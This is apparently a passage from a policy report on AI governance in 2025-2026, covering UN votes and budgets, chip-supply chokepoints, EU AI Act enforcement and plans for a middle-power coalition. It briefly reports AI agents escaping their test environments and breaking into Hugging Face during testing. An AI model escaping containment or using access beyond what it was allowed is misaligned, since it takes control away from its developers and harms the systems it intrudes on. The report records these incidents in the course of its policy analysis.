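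South Korea called the Council's third meeting on AI, in September 2025. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told members that superintelligence was "on the horizon" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, accepted that a race between rivals could threaten humanity's existence, as the arms race had. But he thought it premature for the Council to discuss AI and preferred UN groups open to every country, the Russian state news agency TASS (2025) reported.

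France called the fourth meeting, held on 23 September 2026, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common safety standards. The table compares what each permanent member said there with how it had voted on two General Assembly resolutions in December 2025. One arranged talks in Geneva on military AI, and the other demanded that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons.

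| Permanent member | Position in the Council, September 2026 | Talks on military AI | Human control of nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Governments should build their own expertise and share best practices, without a global regulator | Against | Against |
| China | Countries need stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |
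| Russia | Each state should decide on its own controls | Against | Against |
| France | The world needs an international framework to regulate AI | Did not oppose | Against |
| United Kingdom | Technology companies cannot be left to protect the public | Did not oppose | Against |

Hürriyet Daily News also reports that Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

China sounds much more supportive of international rules than the United States does. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to the Russian site CNews (2026). But China risks little by supporting rules that American opposition makes unlikely. An offer to let foreigners test Chinese models would be better evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers.

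Russia's position is less clear. Three days after the meeting, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the General Assembly that generally accepted rules for AI would require all states to work together as equals (Life.ru, 2026). In October, Russia's ambassador told the Council that he saw no convincing reason for extra limits on military AI (Mosregtoday, 2026). Russia therefore wants every country to help write the rules but opposes new ones for military uses, which concern the Council most.

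None of these meetings appears to have led to a Council resolution on AI. The closest thing to a joint position is a 31 December 2025 statement by Slovenia, Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member of the four. They said that the use of AI must comply with international law and that Council members should "remain seized" of the subject, meaning keep it under review. The Stimson Center points out that they avoided taking any position on how to govern AI.

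The Council may not be trying to write rules. Latvia's ambassador, who presided in November 2026, said it did not intend to create a global regulatory framework, and she left that task to the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). Latvia and Greece have instead started an informal group of experts on emerging threats. The group could help the ten elected members, most of which have small delegations, keep up with the technology.

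Latvia held another debate on 24 November. A Microsoft executive told the Council that attackers can now turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack in less than 24 hours, according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026). The Council can meet within hours in an emergency, but its members would still have to establish whose AI had done what, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

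### How the General Assembly lost its consensus

The General Assembly has done more, and at first the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, supported each other's resolutions. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China among the co-sponsors. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries use AI, again without a vote. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), 140 states supported the Chinese text, including the United States. Neither resolution was binding.

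In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two permanent institutions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who summarize the evidence each year but are not allowed to tell governments what to do about it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Both deal only with non-military AI.

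Negotiators weakened the plan before they adopted it. An earlier draft called for governments to negotiate a declaration on their priorities for AI governance. Under the final text, the chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will instead consult governments on "common understandings", as CADE reported. Neither would be binding, but each government would have had to defend or reject particular sentences in a declaration. Common understandings can be much vaguer and will serve only as material for a later review of the UN's digital policy.

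The United States let the resolution pass without a vote but objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. It forced a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. AP (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian. The panel has two American and two Chinese members, who serve as individuals and not as delegates.

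The vote is the clearest sign that the UN can still act on AI when the leading AI power objects. But the panel cannot enter a laboratory or demand a document, so the United States gave up nothing by being outvoted.

Both institutions began work in 2026. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July, and its chairs produce a summary of each session. In September, the panel issued a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments. The brief was useful because it gave governments an account that came from neither the company nor its government, but it created no duty for any developer. The UN has reached the first degree of constraint, discussing, and has only begun to prepare for the second, setting rules.

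Russia then tested the remaining agreement by proposing a draft on supporting the panel and the Dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The text affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI, called for wider access to the technology and warned against letting a few companies and states monopolize it. A committee of the Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 57 in late November 2026. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news (2026), a Russian site.

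Reports differ on how many countries abstained. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47, while Kommersant (2026) and other Russian outlets give 42. If the higher figure is right, 183 countries took part, about as many as in two other committee votes. But EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for one of those votes and may have confused the two. The draft passed either way, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

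Many of the 57 opponents support UN work on AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate negotiation on digital policy before it had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected more broadly that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

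| Date | Subject | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote | Sponsor |
| July 2024 | AI for developing countries | Adopted without a vote | Supporter |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Did not ask for a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | 117 to 2 | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft, in committee | 79 to 57 | Against |

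The Assembly now has more institutions for AI than it had in 2024, but less agreement about their purpose. The split also goes beyond American opposition. If the Europeans and the developing countries disagree about who should steer the UN's work, a new American president alone would not restore the consensus.

### Talks on military AI

American policy on military AI has also changed. When a committee of the General Assembly approved a text on the subject in November 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in opposing the follow-up, which still passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

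The vote on nuclear command is stranger. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi made a similar promise in 2024. Yet when the Assembly passed a resolution on the same principle by 118 votes to 9, every permanent member except China voted against it. They may have objected to other parts of the text, which also included the goal of eliminating all nuclear weapons. The vote is still bad news for supporters of a UN-centred system, because it suggests that great powers may reject a limit from the Assembly even when they have already accepted a similar one on their own terms.

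Progress on lethal autonomous weapons is slower still. In 2023 an Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 to call for urgent attention to them, with Russia voting against and China abstaining (UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Russia argued that the resolution would undermine existing talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks require consensus, so any member of the convention can block a treaty. Guterres wanted a binding ban by 2026, but that deadline has passed without a treaty. In late November, 72news, relaying the newspaper Vzglyad, reported that governments had put off discussion of AI weapons until 2028, though this claim rests on a single brief report.

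### A smaller and poorer organization

The General Assembly set the UN's regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion, cutting funds by about 15% and staff by nearly 19%. The UN's *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* reports a loss of 2,900 posts. An American delegate welcomed a saving of $570 million for his government and said the cuts had reduced a "bloated bureaucracy". In 2025, private investors put about 83 times as much into American AI companies as the UN's 2026 regular budget, though peacekeeping and many UN agencies have separate budgets.

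The UN does not receive all the money that its members have approved. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). The United States, whose share of the budget is 22%, owed most of that debt. Guterres warned early in 2026 that the UN could run out of cash by July, but it was still operating in the autumn. More countries paid promptly than in the year before, and 95 had paid in full by late March.

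An accounting rule makes the shortage worse. The UN must return unspent money to its members as credits against their future dues, even if it did not spend the money because they never paid it. Suppose the budget is 100 every year, members always pay 80% of what the UN asks for, and the missing money never arrives:

| Year | Budget | Credits for the previous year | Amount the UN asks for | Amount it receives and spends |
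|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 64 |
| 3 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 51 |

By the third year the UN would receive only about half of its approved budget, and its income would be more than a third lower than in the first year. The actual decline is slower because the credits come later and some debtors eventually pay. Guterres asked governments to suspend the rule, but in March 2026 the budget committee put off a decision until its next session.

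The United States has also been leaving international bodies. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 of them, 31 belonging to the UN. The list included the climate panel on which the UN modelled its AI panel, and the International Law Commission, which wrote the conditions for countermeasures. American withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect later that month. Withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN agency that issued a global recommendation on AI ethics, is due to take effect at the end of December.

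The United States is staying in some international bodies. Trump's withdrawal list did not include the IAEA, which inspects other countries' nuclear sites, or the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose standards American airlines use. The United States has also kept its permanent seat on the Security Council. The administration seems willing to stay in bodies that serve a clear American interest, which gives some hope for a narrow, technical AI agency but very little for a broad one.

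### Fewer resolutions from the Council

The UN Security Council adopted 77 resolutions in 2016, 46 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects the closure of some peacekeeping missions, whose mandates no longer need renewing, rather than a reduced capacity to act. The figures also don't measure how much each resolution mattered.

The number of vetoes is an even poorer measure, because governments often drop a draft when they know a permanent member will veto it. Some of the worst disagreements are therefore missing from the count. Permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024 and only two in 2025, not counting amendments, but this doesn't mean they agreed more.

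In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that urged countries not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids this. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the draft should have covered all weapons in space. American officials had recently accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which Russia denied. If the Council cannot reaffirm a ban that all five permanent members accepted decades ago, it is unlikely to agree on a new one for AI.

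### What the three presidents want from the UN

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump issued a short declaration in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The declaration does not mention AI. Of its four points, the first and third concern international institutions, the second oil products, and the fourth nuclear risks.

In the first point, the presidents promised to reform the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges and "conform to its fundamental mission of international peace and security". They did not describe the reform. Veja's *Trump, Xi e Putin publicam ‘declaração de paz’ após reunião trilateral histórica* notes that all three countries have long been reluctant to dilute the veto. In the Kremlin's version, which appears in Report's *China, Russia and US call for UN reform in joint declaration*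 (2026), the leaders reaffirm a commitment to reform, which sounds less like a new plan.

The phrase about peace and security resembles what American diplomats have said about AI. In February, the United States urged the UN to stick to its "core missions" and not to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Security Council, where all three countries have a veto, has the main responsibility for peace and security. The scientific panel and the Dialogue belong to the General Assembly, where they have no veto. A reform that concentrated the UN on peace and security could therefore move AI to the Security Council, where the great powers are strongest, or leave it out altogether.

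China and Russia may want a different reform. Both have called for a larger role for developing countries, many of which voted for the Russian draft on AI a few days later. All three governments could sign the sentence because it committed none of them to a particular change.

In their third point, the presidents said that the consent of states and the immunity of their officials were of "paramount importance", and that the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction. None of the three countries belongs to that court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The court has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, and Trump has imposed sanctions on some of its judges and staff.

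No court is close to judging an AI developer or the officials who supervise one. But the emphasis on consent would count against most of the legal routes around the veto, especially advisory opinions, which don't require it. Three permanent members have now jointly signalled that they would give little weight to courts that act without their permission. France and Britain, which both belong to the International Criminal Court, did not sign.

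### The agreements that governments still make

Governments have not stopped making treaties, however. Several important ones have advanced since 2025, despite the UN's money troubles:

- *Pandemics.* WHO members adopted an agreement in May 2025 on preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines. They left an annex on sharing samples of viruses for later, and countries could not start to sign until they had settled it. The United States took no part.
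- *The high seas.* A UN treaty that allows protected areas in waters belonging to no country took effect in January 2026. China had ratified it. The United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had done neither.
- *Fishing.* A World Trade Organization agreement against subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overused stocks took effect in September 2025. The United States and China had both accepted it.
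- *Cybercrime.* A UN convention on investigating crimes committed with computers opened for signature in October 2025. China, Russia, Britain and France signed, but the United States did not.

In 2025, governments also created a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, open to every member state, to replace a series of temporary groups. Russia and the United States had argued for years about what should follow them.

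These agreements are good evidence that countries can still write rules through the UN, but much weaker evidence that they could write rules for frontier developers there. The pandemic agreement states that the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, a concession to governments that feared for their sovereignty. Both leading AI powers joined the fishing agreement, but neither sees fishing as decisive to the military balance. There is also a gap in that agreement's enforcement. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body for years, so a country that loses a case can now appeal to a body that has no judges to hear it.

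The high seas treaty also shows how long such work takes. Governments started formal discussions in the early 2000s, agreed on the text in 2023 and took more than two further years to bring it into force. They set up the AI panel faster, appointing its members less than 17 months after promising it in September 2024, but they gave it no power over anyone.

### Would a richer UN be any less blocked?

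The UN did not constrain the great powers even when it was stronger, which suggests that decline is not the main reason it cannot constrain them now. In the early 1990s the Cold War had ended and the permanent members of the Security Council often voted together. In 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its nuclear programme, and sent inspectors to make sure that it did. They destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons that had survived the Gulf War. No permanent member had to accept anything similar, and when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's approval, the Council could not stop them.

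The UN had no more power over its strongest members when it was new than it does now. Soviet refusal was enough to defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946, and lack of money played no part.

In 2024 the Biden administration sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI, supported a Chinese one, and sent its secretary of state to chair the Security Council. The UN still had no authority over OpenAI or any other American developer. Trump's opposition has made discussion at the UN harder, but it did not reduce the UN's power over developers, because the UN never had the power to check or compel them.

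Extra money would nevertheless help, and it would help most with the easier degrees of constraint:

| Degree | What more money could provide | What would still block the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing | Staff, faster reports and travel for poorer delegations | Very little, since the Assembly can act over objections |
| Setting rules | Lawyers and engineers to help draft them | States can refuse to join |
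| Checking | Inspectors and laboratories | Home governments can refuse entry |
| Compelling | Almost nothing | The veto |

An AI inspectorate need not be expensive. The IAEA's entire regular budget is less than half a billion euros a year. Rich governments that wanted an AI inspectorate could pay for it without waiting for the UN's finances to recover. Persuading the United States and China to let the inspectors in would be harder.

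Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose debts reach two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The United States may reach that point if it keeps withholding money. It could not then vote against another AI panel, but it could still veto any Security Council order to an American company.

The veto also lets any permanent member block a candidate for Secretary-General. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Council has to recommend his successor to the General Assembly. The Council was still planning informal polls in November, according to Yeni Şafak. A strong supporter of global AI regulation would have to avoid an American veto to get the job.

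The decline may matter more than all this suggests, because the Council can bind every country when its permanent members agree, and it has done so on dangerous technology. In 2004 it unanimously ordered all states, including the permanent members, to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar order could require every state to punish people who use AI to make biological weapons, which is close to the ban that Amodei proposed. None of the five has an obvious interest in letting terrorists do that. But they lack the habit of working together, and the record on space weapons suggests that a quarrel can easily spoil even an uncontroversial text.

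The UN's decline would also do harm if a frightening accident persuaded Washington and Beijing to accept inspections next year. They would want experts from neutral countries who already had agreed methods and secure laboratories, and other governments would want a forum where they could join the deal. The UN could not supply all of this quickly with shrinking staff and unreliable funding. Keohane's point is that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so a panel that governments keep running through bad years could be ready sooner than one they had to restart.

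## What leverage other states have

The General Assembly can outvote the United States, but it has little leverage over an American AI developer because it controls nothing the developer needs. Some governments do have that kind of control. The Netherlands decides who may buy the machines that print advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make the chips, and the European Union can close its market of 450 million people. In principle, these governments could restrain a developer without the Security Council's approval. Ghori goes further in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, claiming that the Netherlands "holds all the chips" in the AI race.

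### The machines that print chips

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller features. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and produces about 70 a year. It also dominates the market for the best older kind, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan.

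Replacing ASML would take many years. An EUV light source alone has more than 450,000 parts, and ASML worked on the technology for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype, but people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but the United States can restrict them too. The US foreign direct product rule can require an American export licence for products made abroad with American technology or software. ASML builds its EUV machines with technology licensed from the US Department of Energy and light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego.

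### When Washington pressed the Dutch

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests whether ASML gives the Netherlands any real power over the United States. Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Dutch to stop selling advanced DUV machines to China, which bought 45% of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2023.

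The United States and the Netherlands reached a deal in January 2023, and the Dutch imposed controls that June. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some less advanced machines as well, and the Dutch later adopted matching rules. One former American official said the Netherlands had acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

The concessions the Dutch seemed to win are weak evidence of leverage. The two sides had agreed in advance on the timetable for the licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024, and the Dutch revoked some of those licences after the Americans complained about the volume of sales. When Dylan asked why Washington had not used its foreign direct product rule sooner, former American officials mainly said they valued their alliances, and some worried that foreign companies would stop using American parts. None mentioned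 fearing Dutch retaliation.

This is one negotiation, and former officials may not want to admit that a small ally worried them. The dispute was also about sales to China, not withholding machines from factories that supply American developers. A Dutch government that feared a catastrophe might accept losses it would never accept for the sake of ASML's Chinese customers. But the Biden administration held back partly out of respect for its allies, and another administration might not.

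IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that Congress is adding the MATCH Act to a defence bill. The act would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of DUV machines in China, and the Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. If it passes anyway, that would support Dylan's conclusion.

Dylan argues that a middle power has leverage only if it meets three conditions:

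- The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls.
- Losing it would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
- The middle power can survive the leading power's response for long enough.

ASML clearly meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, because a halt in deliveries would also ruin ASML's business. The Netherlands looks weakest on the third.

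### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan could hurt American developers faster than the Netherlands could. Its chipmaker TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than four years to go from announcement to mass production. But the company is building more factories there, and each one makes the United States a little less dependent on the island. Taiwan also relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese attack, so no Taiwanese government is likely to risk that protection in a dispute over AI safety.

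South Korea's leverage comes from high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy. SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of it in 2025, and Micron, an American company, made most of the rest. Micron would need years to build enough factories to replace the Korean supply, but the United States would still have a supplier if South Korea stopped exports.

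Japan makes chemicals and tools that chip factories cannot easily do without, such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer. *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, an anonymous web page, puts Japan's share of high-end photoresist at about 75% and its share of the supply of 14 critical materials at more than half. These figures are only a rough guide.

Japan tried something similar in 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, when it tightened export controls on photoresist and two other materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running, and South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making some of the materials themselves. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The episode shows how a threat to supplies encourages customers to find other suppliers. It doesn't show that an embargo would fail, because Japan never cut off supplies completely.

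| Link | Share of supply | Rough time to replace | Who controls exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, Netherlands | 100% | Many years, perhaps a decade | The Netherlands, and the United States through American parts |
| Leading AI chips, Taiwan | Nearly all | Four years or more for each new factory | Taiwan, and the United States through American designs and tools |
| High-bandwidth memory, South Korea | About 80% | Several years | South Korea, and the United States for sales to China |
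| High-end photoresist, Japan | About 75%, on weak evidence | Unclear, probably years | Japan, and the United States for some tools |

The United States has some control over every chokepoint in the table. It has used this power against China, for instance in 2020, when it stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. The chokepoints therefore work best when other countries act with the United States, and nobody has yet used one to restrain an American developer.

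### Chips that developers already own

Even a complete embargo would leave developers with the chips they already have. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 Nvidia H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in their draft treaty, in about four months.

How soon an embargo had an effect would depend on which link in the chip supply chain it cut. If ASML stopped delivering machines, factories would continue to make chips with the ones they had, so the world's supply of computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would do more damage, because ASML's staff work on its machines in customers' factories. Halting chip shipments from Taiwan would have an effect sooner still, but it would also affect makers of phones, cars and medical equipment unless Taiwan could block only AI chips.

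An embargo might still matter a great deal in a race that depends on ever larger data centres. A developer that planned to use ten times as much compute to train its next model would have to wait or find a more efficient method.

### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act gives regulators power over the sale of AI models, whoever makes them and wherever their chips come from. Its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

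The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

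So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered security, safety and copyright. All the companies replied. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

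The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Virkkunen added that formal investigations were possible. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction by mid-October. In late November, the Commission was still gathering information.

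A regulator outside the United States has made American developers answer questions under a law with penalties attached, which is more than any UN body has done. This reaches the third degree of constraint, checking, although the regulator still depends heavily on what the companies choose to tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter asking the EU to verify developers' claims about compute and test results itself, and to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market.

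The Act may not cover the most dangerous stage of development. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree, and a court may have to decide. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

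### How large a fine could be

A fine on OpenAI under the Act in 2026 could hardly have exceeded $600 million. The Act's 3 per cent limit applies to a company's turnover in the previous financial year. OpenAI's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a whole year, was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Its turnover that year must have been lower, because its revenue had been growing. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the run rate was close to $70 billion. A fine of 3 per cent of that figure would have been about $2.1 billion.

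Even the larger fine, $2.1 billion, is small compared with the value of leading the race. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If skipping a safeguard kept the company ahead and raised its value by just 1%, it would gain $14 billion, nearly seven times the fine. The comparison is crude because investors might pay less for a company that regulators keep fining. But a developer that believed AGI was close would probably treat the fine as an ordinary cost.

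Losing the European market would cost a developer more than a fine. If OpenAI earned 15% of its revenue in the EU (an illustrative figure), a ban would cost it $10.5 billion a year at the September run rate, five times the larger fine. But European hospitals, banks and software companies would lose a tool that their American competitors could still use. The Commission would find a ban easier to defend if it applied to one unsafe model and customers could switch to another.

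A ban would do little about Chinese open-weight models that people had already downloaded, or about models that developers used only for their own research.

### Hosting data centres

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that information, a government could at least spot a very large cluster. It could then make the cluster's electricity supply conditional on inspections.

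But a host has little hold over a company that can move its work elsewhere, and the host needs chips that the United States controls. This dependence became much clearer on 19 November 2026, when the US Department of Commerce introduced a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exports to about 40 countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some approved companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

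The rule's main target is China. Chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world need a licence if the data centre provides more computing power than about 750 H100s to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips would take 16 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips already installed abroad can need a new American authorization if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

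In the five newly listed countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter meets reporting rules. A Malaysian data centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence to import chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. This gives the host country a reason to welcome American developers and little room to set conditions for them. The requirement is also an example of one government restraining Chinese developers in other countries. Supporters of a middle-power coalition would like to restrain both American and Chinese developers in this way.

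### Plans for a coalition

Middle powers have begun to act together, though mostly through statements. In October 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Norway and Finland led the group, which included Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain did not sign. Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

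Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a more forceful approach the same month. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members would admit a model to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. They would share testing facilities and an incident reporting system, and agree on red lines around the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. The plan depends on the combined market being too valuable for developers to leave, which is plausible for commercial products.

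The most ambitious plan, published in 2025, aims to prevent superintelligence without help from either superpower at first. Its agreement would take effect once members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. They would then take these steps:

1. Stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of their AI services.
2. Answer dangerous AI research with stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions.
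3. Move on to broad embargoes and, eventually, complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, claim a right of self-defence before an attack has happened.

The economic threshold is easy to reach. The EU and Japan alone account for slightly more than a fifth of world output at market exchange rates. But they have only about 7% of the world's people, so the plan needs India or several other very large countries. India would have to give up much of its trade with the United States to prevent a danger many governments still doubt.

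The last step is the least believable. The UN Charter recognizes self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject any right to strike earlier. Members would also be threatening two nuclear powers. According to the plan itself, economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower expects to win everything.

Other advice to middle powers aims instead to preserve their access to AI. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argues that control of a supply-chain chokepoint is most valuable if AI advances fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap ones. Middle powers would use that control to keep access to the best models, which Washington briefly cut off in June. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly advises these countries to preserve a choice between American and Chinese technology. A government can't easily use the same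 threat to demand both more access to frontier AI and less development of it. If Washington offered the Netherlands guaranteed access in return for steady deliveries, many Dutch voters would probably consider that a good deal.

### Retaliation and dependence

Canada has both yielded to American pressure and resisted it. In June 2025 it dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. When talks failed again in August 2026, the United States imposed a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada matched it, according to GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said Washington had tried to limit his country's freedom to make other trade alliances. So a middle power may resist even its largest customer when it thinks its independence is at stake, but it is less clear that it would do so over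 the safety of another country's AI.

China retaliates too. In late 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations, and European carmakers soon ran short of simple, cheap chips. The Dutch government suspended the order within two months.

A coalition could share the cost of tariffs and shortages. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. That is less than 0.1% of the EU's annual output, so its members could afford to support those suppliers for a while. American military protection would be harder to replace. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and most European countries depend on NATO. An American president could tell each government privately that its security was now in question.

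The United States and China are also competing for partners. The United States runs Pax Silica, an AI supply chain group, and China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan joined both within weeks. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that the US State Department has since said countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they take a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision. Each leader can therefore reward a country for leaving a third group or never joining one.

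### What a coalition could delay or stop

| Joint action | What it could delay | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold lithography machines and servicing | New chip factories, and later the largest data centres | Very little in the first year |
| Withhold chips and memory | The next generation of models | Projects that depend on chips not yet delivered |
| Close markets to unsafe models | Public releases, until developers pass common tests | Legal sales of a particular model to members' citizens |
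| Refuse to host data centres | Expansion abroad | Training on members' own soil |

None of these actions would stop a determined American or Chinese developer from training a model at home on chips it already owned. The delays they cause could still be useful if governments used the time to negotiate. But the actions could backfire if Washington responded by moving the whole supply chain to the United States, which would leave the coalition weaker the next time.

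Using supply chains as leverage also strains a coalition differently from using markets. A developer needs every essential component, so one supplier can block it even if all the others give in. But that supplier then takes all the retaliation, and Taiwan is the country least able to bear it. A market ban spreads the burden more evenly, and losing one member weakens the ban without ending it. Common safety tests are therefore a better place to start than a chip embargo. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center similarly told GZERO Media that middle powers succeed more often on narrow issues.

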